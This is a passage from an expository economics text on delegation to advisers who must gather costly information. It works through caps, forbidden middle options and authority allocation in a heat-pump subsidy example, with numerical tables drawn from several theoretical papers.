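| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

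*The politician's expected loss in the uniform example when the adviser knows the state. Deciding alone costs her 0.0833.*

Full discretion beats even the best mediator up to a bias of 1/4. Above that, a politician who can choose only between the two should keep the decision and use a mediator, who helps until the bias reaches 1/2. The best cap beats both at every bias below 1/2, if she can commit to it. Goltsman and colleagues also show that in this example no binding rule, even one that uses lotteries, improves on the cap.

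Every figure in the table assumes that the adviser's knowledge is free and fixed. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, point out that Dessein and Ottaviani both ranked delegation above advice when the adviser has perfect information for free. In that case, the politician has to consider only how much of the adviser's knowledge each arrangement wastes. If the adviser still has to run the surveys, who makes the decision also affects how many he runs, and Argenziano and colleagues find that advice can then be better than delegation.

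## Authority as a reason to gather information

When the adviser initially knows no more than the politician, the list of subsidies she permits also affects how hard he looks for the right one. In Ball and Gao's model, he raises his effort until its marginal cost, c′(e), equals his return from learning, Δ, so her list affects his effort only through Δ.

If she permits only a subsidy of 0.5, he will set 0.5 whatever the surveys show, so Δ is zero and he runs none. Adding a second option does not help if he would never use it. With a bias of 0.1, his favourite subsidy is never above 1.1, so he would choose 0.6 over 2 in every state and still learn nothing.

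Even a little useful freedom has a large effect. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 would choose 0.6 if he knew nothing. Let her permit every subsidy within a distance h of that guess, where h is at most 1/2. Ignorance costs him 1/12 on average, as it would under full discretion. Knowledge now leaves him a loss whenever his favourite lies outside the permitted range, and this averages (2/3)(1/2 − h)³. The difference is

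Δ = (1/12)[1 − (1 − 2h)³].

If the agent may choose any subsidy from 0.5 to 0.7, his return from learning is 49 per cent of what it would be under full discretion. A range from 0.35 to 0.85 raises this to 88 per cent. The politician could push the return, Δ, above its full-discretion value of 1/12 by forbidding the subsidies closest to the agent's uninformed guess, which would make the agent worse off if he stayed uninformed.

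How much research a given Δ buys depends on the cost of effort. With the exponential cost function used earlier, he chooses

e = 1 − exp(−Δ/κ).

The total cost approaches κ as e approaches 1, so κ is roughly the cost of learning the state for certain. Suppose κ is 0.25, three times Δ, the value of knowing the state to an adviser with full discretion. His research then succeeds with probability 0.28. If he may choose only a decision from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability falls to 0.15.

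### Why bias alone does not change his effort

Under full discretion, the adviser's return from learning is 1/12 whatever his bias, because the bias raises the subsidy he would choose without learning by as much as it raises his favourite subsidy in each state. The return is independent of his bias for any loss that depends only on the distance between the decision and his favourite, not just squared loss.

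The adviser's bias leaves his return from learning, Δ, unchanged only if it is the same in every state. If his favourite subsidy instead rises by s for every unit by which the state rises, Δ is s²/12. An overcautious adviser who responds a quarter as strongly as the politician would has a sixteenth of the usual return, and with κ at 0.25 his research succeeds only 2 per cent of the time. One who overreacts by half succeeds 53 per cent of the time. The bias also matters when the adviser's choice is limited. When the bias is 0.2, the best cap for an informed adviser is 0.8, and this cap lowers Δ from 0.083 to 0.062 because he can no longer respond fully when he learns that the state is high.

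The calculation also assumes that the adviser cares about the subsidy itself. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, study a legislature that gives discretion over policy to officials, some of whom care about policy and some only about material rewards. Discretion gives the indifferent officials no reason to learn, since their Δ is zero under every list. In equilibrium, only officials with policy preferences become experts and stay in government. The legislature would prefer indifferent experts, who would faithfully carry out its wishes, but it cannot get indifferent officials to become experts.

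Gailmard and Patty add that much official expertise has little value outside the job. An official who expects to lose his post soon has less reason to acquire it, so they see secure tenure as a complement to discretion. The uniform example gives a rough size for this effect. If the same research settled two such subsidies instead of one, the adviser's return would double to 1/6, and with κ at 0.25 his chance of success would rise from 0.28 to 0.49. The politician's adviser fits this account well, since he wants lower emissions whether or not anyone rewards him for it.

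An agent who worries about keeping his post may learn less under full discretion than one who does not. *Constraining to Motivate* (2021) analyses a choice about how far to take a reform, where a moderate reform looks best to someone who knows nothing. The agent shares the principal's aims, but she cannot be sure of this and keeps only agents who choose at least the moderate reform. He therefore gains nothing from discovering that a smaller reform would be right. If the right choice is equally likely to be no reform or one twice the moderate size, this halves the value of learning to him. When learning costs more than the halved value but less than the full value, he picks the moderate reform without finding out which choice is right, although he would have found out if his post were secure.

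### How much bias she can accept

The earlier rule for choosing between full discretion and deciding alone carries over to any distribution of the state. If Var(θ) is the variance of the state, the politician should prefer full discretion when

β² < e·Var(θ).

If the principal delegates, she is certain to lose from the agent's bias but has only a chance e of removing her uncertainty. With κ at 0.25, e is 0.28 and the right-hand side is about 0.0236, so she can accept a bias of up to 0.154, compared with 0.289 if he already knew the state. She would therefore gain by delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.2 if he already knew the state. If he has to pay this much for information, she loses 0.100 by giving him full discretion and 0.083 by deciding herself.

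| Cost of research κ | Chance that research succeeds | Politician's loss when β = 0.1 | Largest acceptable bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.011 | 0.286 |
| 1/12 | 0.63 | 0.041 | 0.230 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.070 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.087 | 0.082 |

*Full discretion in the uniform example, for an adviser who must pay to learn. Deciding alone costs the politician 0.083.*

Uncertainty enters this rule twice because, under full discretion, the variance is also the adviser's gain from learning the state. When earlier schemes have narrowed the right subsidy to a range 0.3 wide, as in the earlier case, the variance falls to 0.0075. With κ at 0.25, his chance of success falls to 0.03, and the largest bias she can accept falls from 0.154 to 0.015. If he already knew the state, it would fall only from 0.289 to 0.087. The largest acceptable bias is roughly proportional to the variance when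 research is expensive, but to its square root when the adviser is already informed. Her case for delegating both the research and the decision is therefore strongest when uncertainty is greatest.

### When the principal investigates too

So far the politician has done no research of her own. In Aghion and Tirole's model both parties investigate, and the party with the right to decide may follow the other. They call this right formal authority, and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow its top executives, who in turn often approve whatever their divisions propose. A superior who knows less than her subordinate, and whose aims are not too different from his, approves his proposal because her own choice would probably be worse.

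The two parties choose one project from several, or none. Each has at least one project so bad for them that they would propose nothing without information. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. On average, his favourite is worth pB to her and hers is worth ab to him, where the fractions p and a measure how much each gains when the other's favourite is chosen. She learns every project's value with probability E, and he does with probability e. Learning takes effort, and the marginal cost of effort rises for each of them.

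If the principal keeps formal authority, she imposes her favourite project when she is informed and otherwise approves the agent's proposal. His knowledge matters only when she has learned nothing, so his return from learning is (1 − E)b. If he has formal authority, his knowledge always determines the choice. But if he learns nothing, she may still propose a project worth ab to him, so his return from learning is b − aEb. The same reasoning gives her returns.

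| Who has formal authority | Principal's return from learning | Agent's return from learning |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | (1 − pe)B | (1 − E)b |
| Agent | (1 − e)B | (1 − aE)b |

*Each party increases effort until its marginal cost equals the return shown.*

For a given E, giving the agent formal authority raises his return from learning by (1 − a)Eb. This gain is zero if the principal never learns anything, since the agent then already has real authority, or if he likes her favourite project as much as his own. Delegation also reduces her return from learning, so she investigates less, which further encourages him to investigate.

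She loses control of the decision when she delegates, but this matters only when both are informed. With efforts unchanged, her expected loss is therefore Ee(1 − p)B. Suppose B and b are 1, his costs follow the exponential example with κ at 0.5, and she learns the projects' values with a fixed probability of 0.3. His favourite is worth 0.95 to her and hers is worth 0.5 to him. If she keeps authority, he succeeds with probability 0.75 and her expected gain is 0.801. If she delegates, he succeeds with probability 0.82 and her expected gain rises to 0.831. If her favourite were instead worth 0.95 to him, he would hardly mind her overruling him, so the right to decide would add little to his effort. Her expected gain if she delegated would then be 0.794, so she should keep authority and get 0.801.

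Aghion and Tirole conclude that delegation suits decisions that matter a lot to the agent and little to the principal, but not matters she already understands well, such as a firm's core business. If E is at least as large as p, a principal who had given up authority would prefer the agent to stay ignorant, because he would then follow her proposal.

A principal who keeps formal authority may still gain from being too busy to use it. In the same numerical example, a principal who could never learn anything would have an expected payoff of 0.821, compared with 0.801 if she had a 30 per cent chance of learning for free. She gains because the agent raises his effort from 0.75 to 0.86 when she cannot learn, and his favourite project is nearly as good for her as her own. She cannot get this result by promising to leave him alone, because she will want to check his proposal once he has made it.

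A principal can make her promise not to interfere credible by having too many subordinates to supervise closely. Aghion and Tirole show that the best number always overloads her, in the sense that one more subordinate would reduce her profit if everyone's effort stayed the same. They add that announcing a plan to play golf would not work, since she could always come back to the office. Urgency also helps make the promise credible, because she has little time to check a decision about a product that will soon be obsolete.

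The principal's ability to overrule the agent also affects what he tells her. Suppose he already knows something that would make her own investigation easier. If she holds formal authority, sharing it makes her more likely to impose her preferred option, which is worth ab to him, and makes him less likely to get his own, which he would otherwise get with probability e. He therefore shares what he knows only if a is greater than e.

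### When authority makes him complacent

The gain in initiative depends on what an uninformed agent can do with his authority. In the model above, he can do nothing useful alone. Suppose there is also a project he likes and she dislikes, and he can choose it without any research. Aghion and Tirole show that delegating can then reduce his effort, because he no longer needs to learn anything to get a tolerable result. They propose forbidding that project or letting her veto it.

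The adviser with full discretion over the subsidy is closer to this case, since he can always fall back on 1/2 + β. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) also finds that delegation can discourage effort, in a model where the adviser and decision-maker disagree about the facts and he gathers evidence to persuade her. *Delegation and Decision Process in Organizations* (Itoh and Morita, 2023) attributes this effect to complacency, since an agent who can impose his own default loses less by staying uninformed.

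Itoh and Morita study a choice between two projects where the principal leans at least as strongly towards her favourite as the agent does towards his. When his job ends with the choice of project, she always keeps the decision. Delegating can be better for her if he also has to carry the project out. He works harder on a project he likes, so he has more to gain from finding out whether it is likely to succeed. This favours giving authority to someone who will have to carry out the chosen project, such as the head of the agency that runs the heat-pump scheme.

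### When a better-informed delegate does harm

Under full discretion in the uniform example, the politician always benefits when the adviser knows more, because even an ignorant adviser acts on his bias, and learning the state only makes him more accurate. With fewer options, ignorance can keep his bias from having any effect. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out the consequences in a setting with two states and two actions, where the principal can either act on a public signal or leave the decision to an agent who also has private information.

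Suppose the politician only has to decide whether to launch the scheme. She gains 2 if it works and loses 3 if it fails, so she wants to launch when the probability of success is at least 0.6. The adviser wants to launch when it is at least 0.4. Both start from a probability of 0.3, so neither would launch yet.

- If his research can only move the probability to 0.25 or 0.35, he never launches, and she loses nothing by delegating.
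- If it moves the probability to 0.1 or 0.5, each equally likely, he launches at 0.5. She expects to lose 0.5 when he does, or 0.25 on average.
- If it moves the probability to 0.1 or, one time in three, to 0.7, he launches only when she would have done so, and she gains 0.17 on average.

In this setting, delegation is strictly better for the principal only if she would agree with the agent's choice whatever he learns. His information must therefore shift beliefs by more than the width of the range in which the two disagree, here 0.4 to 0.6. Xu also proves that a better-informed agent never harms a principal who can decide case by case whether to delegate. In the example, she would keep the decision when facing the adviser who might reach a belief of 0.5. This result matters for rules that require a person to make the final decision after seeing an algorithm's prediction, because such rules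 remove the choice of whether to delegate.

### Trusting him with one decision or with all of them

The rule β² < e·Var(θ) concerns a single question, but being willing to let someone make every decision requires far more. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) consider a person who could use an expert's opinions in place of her own, while her aims stay the same. They prove that she prefers to do so in every possible decision exactly when she totally trusts the expert, meaning that for any quantity, if she learned that he expects it to be at least some number, she would expect that too.

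The politician's adviser meets this condition as far as his beliefs go. He learns the state if his research succeeds and otherwise shares her beliefs. If he had no bias, he would therefore never do worse than she would alone, however little research he did. Any bias removes this guarantee. If both know that the right subsidy is 0.5 and the law permits only 0.5 and 0.6, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 picks 0.6, while she would have picked 0.5.

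Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, generalise the point to agents whose values differ from the principal's, with AI systems as their main application. Under some technical conditions, she should be willing to delegate every problem only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead her to rank the available acts as he does. Delegating a narrower class of problems requires much less. In one of their examples, the principal puts the probability of rain at 0.5 and will face a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. The agent will put the probability at either 0.6 or 0.4. She believes he is underconfident, and that it will certainly rain if he says 0.6 and certainly stay dry if he says 0.4. She should let him decide whatever the price. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, he bets only when it is going to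 rain, and at any other price he does what she would have done alone. She would still disagree with some of his choices if she knew his probability. At a price of 0.9, he would decline the bet even with his probability at 0.6, when she would be sure of winning.

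## Forbidding the middle options to an unbiased agent

The politician can make learning more valuable to the adviser than it would be under full discretion by forbidding the subsidies the adviser would choose if he had learned nothing. Szalay studies this method for an unbiased adviser, so the adviser and the politician disagree only about how much research the adviser should do.

### An example with three states

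Szalay's introductory example has three states and three decisions. In the heat-pump scheme, suppose the right subsidy is low with probability 3/8, medium with probability 1/4 and high with probability 3/8. Each party loses nothing if the subsidy is right, 4 if it is one step off and 16 if two steps off. The adviser can pay a cost c to learn the state for certain.

An adviser who has not learned the state picks the medium subsidy. This subsidy is one step off with probability 3/4, so each party's expected payoff is −3. If he learns the state, each party gets 0, before subtracting his cost of learning it. He is therefore willing to pay up to 3 for the information, although it is worth 6 to the two of them together.

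Now let the politician forbid the medium subsidy. An ignorant adviser has to gamble on low or high, and either choice gives an expected payoff of

−(1/4 × 4 + 3/8 × 16) = −7.

The ban hurts an informed adviser only when the medium subsidy is the right one. He then loses 4, and this happens a quarter of the time, so his expected payoff is −1. The ban lowers his expected payoff by 4 if he is uninformed but by only 1 if he is informed, so his return from learning rises from 3 to 6.

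| Cost of learning c | Joint payoff, medium allowed | Joint payoff, medium forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | −c (he learns) | −2 − c (he learns) |
| 3 to 4 | −6 (he does not learn) | −2 − c (he learns): better |
| 4 to 6 | −6 (he does not learn) | −2 − c (he learns): worse |
| Above 6 | −6 (he does not learn) | −14 (he does not learn) |

*The sum of the two parties' payoffs in Szalay's example, after the adviser's cost.*

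The ban raises their joint payoff only when c is between 3 and 4. The politician would like it at any cost between 3 and 6, because her payoff rises from −3 to −1. The adviser's payoff falls from −3 to −1 − c. If c is 3.5, he loses 1.5, so she can raise his fixed salary by that amount and still gain 0.5. If c is 5, he loses 3, which is more than she gains. At such costs, whether she should forbid the medium subsidy depends on whether she has to compensate him.

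Szalay applies the example to judges. Suppose the nature of a crime is clear and the only question is whether the defendant committed it. The evidence may incriminate him, exonerate him or be insufficient for either, but the judge can only convict or acquit. Szalay argues that the lack of a compromise verdict gives the judge a reason to work through both sides' arguments.

### One gap, and no limits at the extremes

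Szalay proves that when the decision can be any number in a range, the best list of allowed decisions leaves out at most one interval, centred on the best uninformed guess. To punish the adviser for failing to learn, the politician has to make him move some distance δ away from that guess. She must then forbid every decision less than δ from the guess, because he would otherwise choose one of those. Forbidding decisions further away would not hurt an uninformed adviser, but it would make an informed one less accurate and so reduce his reason to learn.

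Forbidding the middle options reverses the advice for a biased adviser who already knows the state, where the politician limits high subsidies and leaves the middle open. The result also holds for any distribution of the state, whereas the case for a simple cap depended on the distribution's shape.

In the uniform example with no bias, the best uninformed guess is 1/2. Suppose the politician forbids every subsidy strictly between 1/2 − δ and 1/2 + δ. An ignorant adviser goes to one edge of the gap, and his expected loss rises from 1/12 to 1/12 + δ². An informed adviser loses (2/3)δ³ on average, as calculated earlier for a gap. His return from learning is therefore

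Δ = 1/12 + δ² − (2/3)δ³.

Δ, the adviser's gain from being informed, increases with δ up to 1/2. An ignorant adviser has to move his choice by the full δ every time, while an informed one has to move only if the state falls inside the gap, and then by less than δ. If the politician forbids subsidies between 0.4 and 0.6 (δ = 0.1), the adviser's expected loss rises by 0.0100 if he is ignorant and by 0.0007 if he is informed, so Δ rises by about 11 per cent.

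With the widest gap, she permits only 0 and 1, and Δ is 1/4, three times its value under full discretion. But she would lose 1/12 on average even if the adviser always learned the state, the same as if she decided alone. The best gap must therefore be narrower, as Ball and Gao note.

### When a gap pays the politician

Because the adviser's research may fail, the politician sometimes has to live with the punishment she designed for him. If she doesn't have to compensate him, her expected loss is

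(1 − e)(1/12 + δ²) + e(2/3)δ³.

If the gap is very narrow, its expected harm is about (1 − e)δ². The adviser's research fails with probability 1 − e, in which case the gap causes her a loss of δ². When the research succeeds, her loss is proportional to δ³, which is negligible by comparison.

The benefit comes through his effort. Since he works until c′(e) = Δ, and Δ rises by about δ², his effort rises by δ²/c″(e), where c″ measures how quickly the marginal cost of effort climbs. Each unit of extra success is worth Δ to her too, because their aims are the same, and Δ equals c′(e). The gain is therefore δ²c′(e)/c″(e), and a narrow gap pays if

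c′(e)/c″(e) > 1 − e,

with e taken at its full-discretion value. The left side measures how readily he responds to a stronger incentive, and the right side is how often his research fails.

With the exponential cost function, c′(e)/c″(e) equals (1 − e)Δ/κ, so the condition reduces to Δ > κ. Ball and Gao give the limit as κ = 1/12. If κ is 0.25, forbidding subsidies between 0.4 and 0.6 would raise the adviser's chance of success from 28 to 31 per cent. It would also raise the politician's loss from 0.060 to 0.065, because the adviser would usually remain uninformed and could not choose 1/2.

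| Cost of research κ | Best range to forbid | Chance of success, without → with the gap | Politician's loss, without → with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.984 → 0.986 | 0.00129 → 0.00126 |
| 1/32 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.931 → 0.947 | 0.00579 → 0.00544 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.811 → 0.854 | 0.01574 → 0.01515 |
| 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.696 → 0.714 | 0.02534 → 0.02526 |
| 1/12 or more | none | no change | no change |

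*The best gap for an unbiased adviser in the uniform example, when the politician does not compensate him.*

In this example, even the best gap reduces her loss by at most about 6 per cent, although she may have to forbid nearly a quarter of all subsidies.

### Paying the adviser for his lost freedom

Szalay's own condition for a narrow gap is stricter:

c′(e)/c″(e) > (1 + α)(1 − e).

Here α is the weight the agent puts on a good decision, relative to the principal's. In Szalay's main model, the principal pays a fixed wage just high enough for the agent to accept the job, so she has to raise it if a gap makes the job less attractive. When his research fails, the gap lowers her payoff by δ² directly and by another αδ² through the higher wage. She has to pay him almost nothing for his extra effort, because he was already choosing the effort that suited him best, and a small change from that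 level barely affects his payoff.

The factor disappears if the agent would take the job even at the lowest possible wage, a case that Szalay treats separately. If the agent cares as much about the decision as the principal does, α is 1 and the difference is large. In the uniform example, research costs must then be below 1/24 instead of 1/12 before any gap is worthwhile.

Compensation also shrinks the gap. In a case Szalay calculates, with a uniform state, an α of 1 and research costs equivalent to a κ of 1/32 in the uniform example, the best gap removes about 4.5 per cent of the possible decisions. It would remove 19 per cent at the same research cost if the politician did not have to compensate the adviser.

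The best gap is wider when the middle decisions are seldom right. Szalay changes the distribution so that the state is at one of the two extremes 99 per cent of the time and uniformly distributed otherwise. The best gap then covers about 17 per cent of decisions, and if the extremes are likely enough, the principal permits nothing else. An informed agent hardly ever wants the middle, so forbidding it does almost no harm. The gap also achieves very little, because the stakes are now so high for the agent that his research would succeed more than 99.9 per cent of the time without it.

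### Why only middling motivation calls for limits

A gap is useful when the adviser cares a moderate amount about the subsidy. An adviser who cares little does little research with or without a gap, so the gap mostly hurts both parties. One who cares a great deal almost always succeeds, so there is little left to gain.

Suppose effort e lowers the adviser's payoff by e²/2, and knowing the state is worth 1 to the politician and α to the adviser. With full discretion, his research succeeds with probability α, capped at 1. If she compensates him, Szalay's condition becomes α > (1 + α)(1 − α), so a gap in the permitted options becomes worthwhile when α exceeds about 0.62. Once α reaches 1, he learns the state for certain without any limits on his options.

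With costs of this kind, which allow the adviser to reach certainty, the best gap widens as α rises until it is wide enough to make him certain to succeed. After that, a more motivated adviser needs a narrower gap to reach certainty, until he needs none. In the exponential example, the adviser can never reach certainty, so the best gap shrinks towards zero as the cost of research falls but does not disappear.

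Szalay offers several cases in which such limits may exist. Political science departments cannot interview job candidates before inviting them to campus, so their recruiting committees must either reject a candidate or pay for a visit, while economics committees have the middle option of an interview. Competition authorities must sometimes give an unambiguous answer on whether a merger would harm consumers. Some firms have a culture of activism that discourages managers from staying with the status quo, which may push them to examine possible innovations more closely, though they will sometimes have to gamble on one. These are interpretations, and Szalay does not measure whether the limits lead people to do more research. Each rule could also have another purpose. For example, a court may have only two verdicts because a half-conviction would be unjust.

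### What the argument takes for granted

The gap works only if the politician cannot lift the ban after the research fails, even with the adviser's consent. With a biased adviser, lifting a limit would usually please one of them and hurt the other, but here both would welcome it. If she has forbidden the subsidies between 0.38 and 0.62 and his research fails, each of them would lose 0.014 less at 1/2 than at either edge of the gap. An adviser who expects her to relent has a return of only 1/12 again, so he works no harder than he would without the gap.

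The model also assumes that research either reveals the state or reveals nothing. Szalay considers an alternative in which the adviser always gets a signal with normally distributed errors, and effort makes it more precise. The more precise the signal, the more weight he gives it, and the further his best guess tends to move from his initial one. Careful research makes him less likely to want a forbidden decision, so a gap still encourages such research and may still benefit the principal. Szalay could not work out the best list in general, because effort no longer acts on one particular guess.

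The calculation changes with Ottaviani's signal, which is right with probability t and otherwise a random draw. In the uniform example, the adviser's best guess is then equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width t centred on 1/2. A narrow gap lowers both parties' payoffs by (2/3)δ³/t, and a more accurate signal reduces this loss. If C(t) is the cost of accuracy, an adviser who chooses an intermediate t must have C″(t) above 1/6, or he would gain by increasing t further. A narrow gap still benefits the politician if C″(t) is also below 1/3, but the loss and the benefit are now both proportional to δ³, so a narrow gap matters even less.

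The model also leaves out the adviser's career concerns, which could make a gap unnecessary.

The assumption that both parties want the same thing can hold even when their underlying interests differ. A fund manager who doesn't care about returns as such still wants what his client wants if his pay rises in proportion to them. In an earlier version of the model, Szalay let the agent have a bias that the principal does not know. The principal should still forbid the middle if her favourite decision and the agent's are closely correlated. If the correlation is weak, she has little use for his information and should limit the extreme decisions instead.

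### Making the default unattractive

The politician can achieve something similar without removing any option, by changing what happens when nobody has found out much. Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, studies a group that has to choose between two alternatives. Each member gathers evidence at his own expense while the whole group benefits, so everyone gathers too little. Li shows that the group can gain by committing to a conservative rule, under which it rejects the alternative it initially favours unless the evidence for it is strong, even when weaker evidence would persuade every member.

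Suppose that a single adviser and the politician each gain 1 if the heat-pump scheme succeeds and lose 1 if it fails, and that it has a 0.7 chance of success. If the scheme goes ahead unless he finds evidence against it, each expects 0.4 if he learns nothing and 0.7 if he learns whether it will work, so his return from learning is 0.3. If it goes ahead only when he proves that it will work, each gets 0 if he learns nothing, so his return is 0.7. With exponential costs and a κ of 0.2, the second rule raises his chance of learning whether the scheme will work from 0.78 to 0.97 and the politician's expected payoff from 0.63 to 0.68. With a κ of 1, it raises his chance from 0.26 to 0.50 but lowers her payoff from 0.48 to 0.35, because too many good schemes never start.

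The rule works here only because the politician can check the evidence. Otherwise, an adviser whose research had failed would claim it had succeeded, since he too believes the scheme is worth launching. Szalay's gap works without this check because it removes the choice an ignorant adviser would like to make. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) describes over-caution, voting and delay as partial remedies for incentive problems of this kind.

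*Information Acquisition in Committees* (2007) studies committees whose members report privately, so nobody can verify who did any research. All members share the designer's aims, and each can pay for one signal of fixed accuracy. If the designer always used the reports in the best possible way, the committee might have to be small, because an extra member would expect his report to matter too little to justify paying for a signal. Gerardi and Yariv find that when research is cheap enough, the designer does better with a larger committee and a rule that sometimes goes against the evidence. If signals are very accurate, the rule should do so when the reports are almost evenly split, which rarely happens. Unlike in Li's model, the rule need not lean against the group's favourite. The direction it leans depends on which finding a member who skipped the research would be more tempted to report.

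All of these rules require the designer to commit to a decision she may regret. A second paper by Gerardi and Yariv, *Costly Expertise* (2007), considers a principal who cannot commit but can choose her experts. She must continue or abort a project that is equally likely to be great or inferior. Without information she would abort, because she worries more about continuing an inferior project than about aborting a great one. Within the class of research costs the paper considers, her best plan is to consult up to two experts in turn. If the first expert's signal is bad, she aborts. If it is good, she consults the second and follows his signal.

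Both experts should lean the opposite way from her, so strongly that they care only about the loss of a great project. Since she will abort unless both signals are good, such experts have the most to lose from poor research. With one of the cost functions Gerardi and Yariv suggest, c′(p) = (p − 1/2)/(2(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the expert's signal is right, the two signals are right with probabilities 0.72 and 0.80. If she instead chose experts who cared only about avoiding an inferior project, the probabilities would be 0.61 and 0.72. She has no reason to go back on the plan, because she wants to abort anyway when the evidence is weak. But if she is too strongly inclined to abort, even two good signals cannot persuade her to go ahead. The experts would then have no reason to learn anything, and she does best to decide without them.

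## The best limits on a biased agent who must pay to learn

The politician sets a cap for a biased adviser who knows the state and leaves a gap for an unbiased one who has to learn it. Ball and Gao find that when the adviser is biased and also has to pay for his information, she usually needs both. She forbids the subsidies around his uninformed favourite, which is 1/2 + β in the uniform example, and sets a higher cap than she would for an informed adviser.

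Her expected loss from any list is

(1 − e) × (her loss if his research fails) + e × (her loss if it succeeds).

The list affects both of these losses, and it also determines e through his return from learning, Δ. With an informed adviser, only his informed choices matter. The best list for that case is therefore the natural starting point, and she should depart from it only if she gains more from a better guess or extra research than she loses on his informed choices.

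### Why his favourite guess should be off the list

Suppose the adviser has full discretion. If his research fails he chooses 1/2 + β, while the politician would choose 1/2. Now let her forbid every subsidy less than δ away from 1/2 + β. An ignorant adviser likes the two edges of this gap equally, and Ball and Gao assume that he takes the lower one, which she prefers. (She can make sure of this by starting the upper range a hair higher.) Her expected loss is then

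(1 − e)[1/12 + (β − δ)²] + e[β² + (2/3)δ³].

For a very narrow gap, the loss when he is ignorant falls by about 2βδ. The loss when he is informed rises only in proportion to δ³, and his effort changes only in proportion to δ². At δ = 0, her loss therefore changes at the rate

−2(1 − e)β.

This is negative for every positive bias, however much research costs. With an unbiased adviser it is zero, so Szalay needed a condition on the cost of research before any gap was worthwhile. In Szalay's model, moving the ignorant adviser away from his favourite guess always hurt the politician as well, whereas with a biased adviser the first part of the move takes him towards her favourite.

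When the adviser's bias is 0.1 and research costs are κ = 1/12, forbidding subsidies between 0.5 and 0.7 makes an uninformed adviser choose 0.5, as the politician would. It also raises the chance that his research succeeds from 0.63 to 0.67. The politician's loss falls from 0.0407 to 0.0346, and slightly more than half of the improvement comes from the adviser's better choice when he is uninformed.

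The earlier condition, that a gap helps the politician if the density of the state falls steeply enough, leads to the same conclusion. An adviser whose research has failed behaves like one who has learned that the state is 1/2. Ball and Gao point out that the distribution of the states he acts on therefore has a spike at its average, and that the density falls as steeply as possible to the right of a spike.

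### Correcting his guess and making him work

The gap has two purposes, and Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, isolates one of them. In this working paper, which became *Delegation to a possibly ignorant agent* (2018), the agent learns the state with a fixed probability that neither party can change. Semenov's agent wants lower decisions than the principal, so his results appear here in mirror image. With a fixed e, the best gap in the uniform example satisfies

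eδ² = (1 − e)(β − δ),

as long as the adviser still has a range to choose from above it. The left side is the harm to informed choices from widening the gap a little, and the right side is the gain from a less biased guess. The solution always has δ below β, so the gap never pushes an ignorant adviser past the politician's own favourite. If the bias is 0.1 and he is informed 63 per cent of the time, she should forbid subsidies between 0.51 and 0.69 and keep the cap at 0.9, as if he were always informed.

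When the adviser chooses his effort, the gap must also motivate him. With the same bias and κ = 1/12, the best gap runs from 0.44 to 0.76, nearly twice as wide, and the cap rises to 0.95. If his research fails, he sets the subsidy at 0.44. Her ideal subsidy is then 0.5 and his is 0.6, so both would prefer 0.5 to 0.44. Here too, the arrangement works only if she cannot lift the ban after the research fails.

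The cap rises because a low cap discourages research. Let w be the probability that the state is high enough for the cap to bind. In the uniform example the cap is 1 + β − w, and the adviser's return from learning is

Δ = 1/12 + δ² − (2/3)δ³ − w³/3.

Write e′ for the increase in his chance of success per unit of Δ, and G for the politician's gain when his research succeeds. When the adviser has a range to choose from above the gap, the best cap has

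w = 2β × e/(e + e′G).

If the adviser is already informed, effort does not respond to the limits, so e′ = 0 and w = 2β, which gives the familiar cap of 1 − β. When effort does respond, w is smaller and the cap is higher. With a bias of 0.1 and κ = 1/12, a cap of 0.9 with no gap would be slightly worse for the principal than full discretion (a loss of 0.0408 rather than 0.0407), because the harm from discouraging effort exceeds the benefit of controlling the adviser's bias.

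| Cost of research κ | Best list | Chance of success, full discretion → best list | Politician's loss, full discretion → best list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.54, 0.66 to 0.91 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.0113 → 0.0099 |
| 1/12 | 0.10 to 0.44, 0.76 to 0.95 | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.0407 → 0.0330 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.48, 0.72 to 0.98 | 0.28 → 0.32 | 0.0697 → 0.0603 |
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.49, 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.0867 → 0.0768 |

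*The uniform example with a bias of 0.1. Deciding alone costs the politician 0.0833.*

The gap is widest when research costs are moderate, as it was for an unbiased agent. But when research is very expensive, the principal still needs a gap, almost entirely to bring the biased agent's guess close to 1/2.

In the last row, the politician would rather decide alone than give full discretion, but the best list is better for her than either. In the uniform example, some delegation is worthwhile at every bias below 1/2, however expensive research is, because she could limit the adviser to subsidies from β to 1/2. An uninformed adviser would then pick 1/2, as she would if she decided alone, and an informed one would pick a lower subsidy only when the state was low enough that she would prefer it too.

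Semenov extends the model to an agent who can raise his chance of learning, and argues that the best list of allowed decisions keeps the same structure because its structure in the original model did not depend on that chance. Ball and Gao object that this argument overlooks how the list changes the agent's effort. Semenov does find that a sufficiently biased agent should get more choice when he can exert effort than when he can't.

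Stefan Elbl Droguett, a doctoral student at Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a working paper in which a biased employee pays either a lump sum for information or a cost that depends on his effort. With a lump sum, he gets more discretion as the cost rises, until complete discretion is best despite the two parties' disagreement. When the cost depends on effort, a higher cost brings him more discretion if his bias is low and less if it is high, which fits the uniform example.

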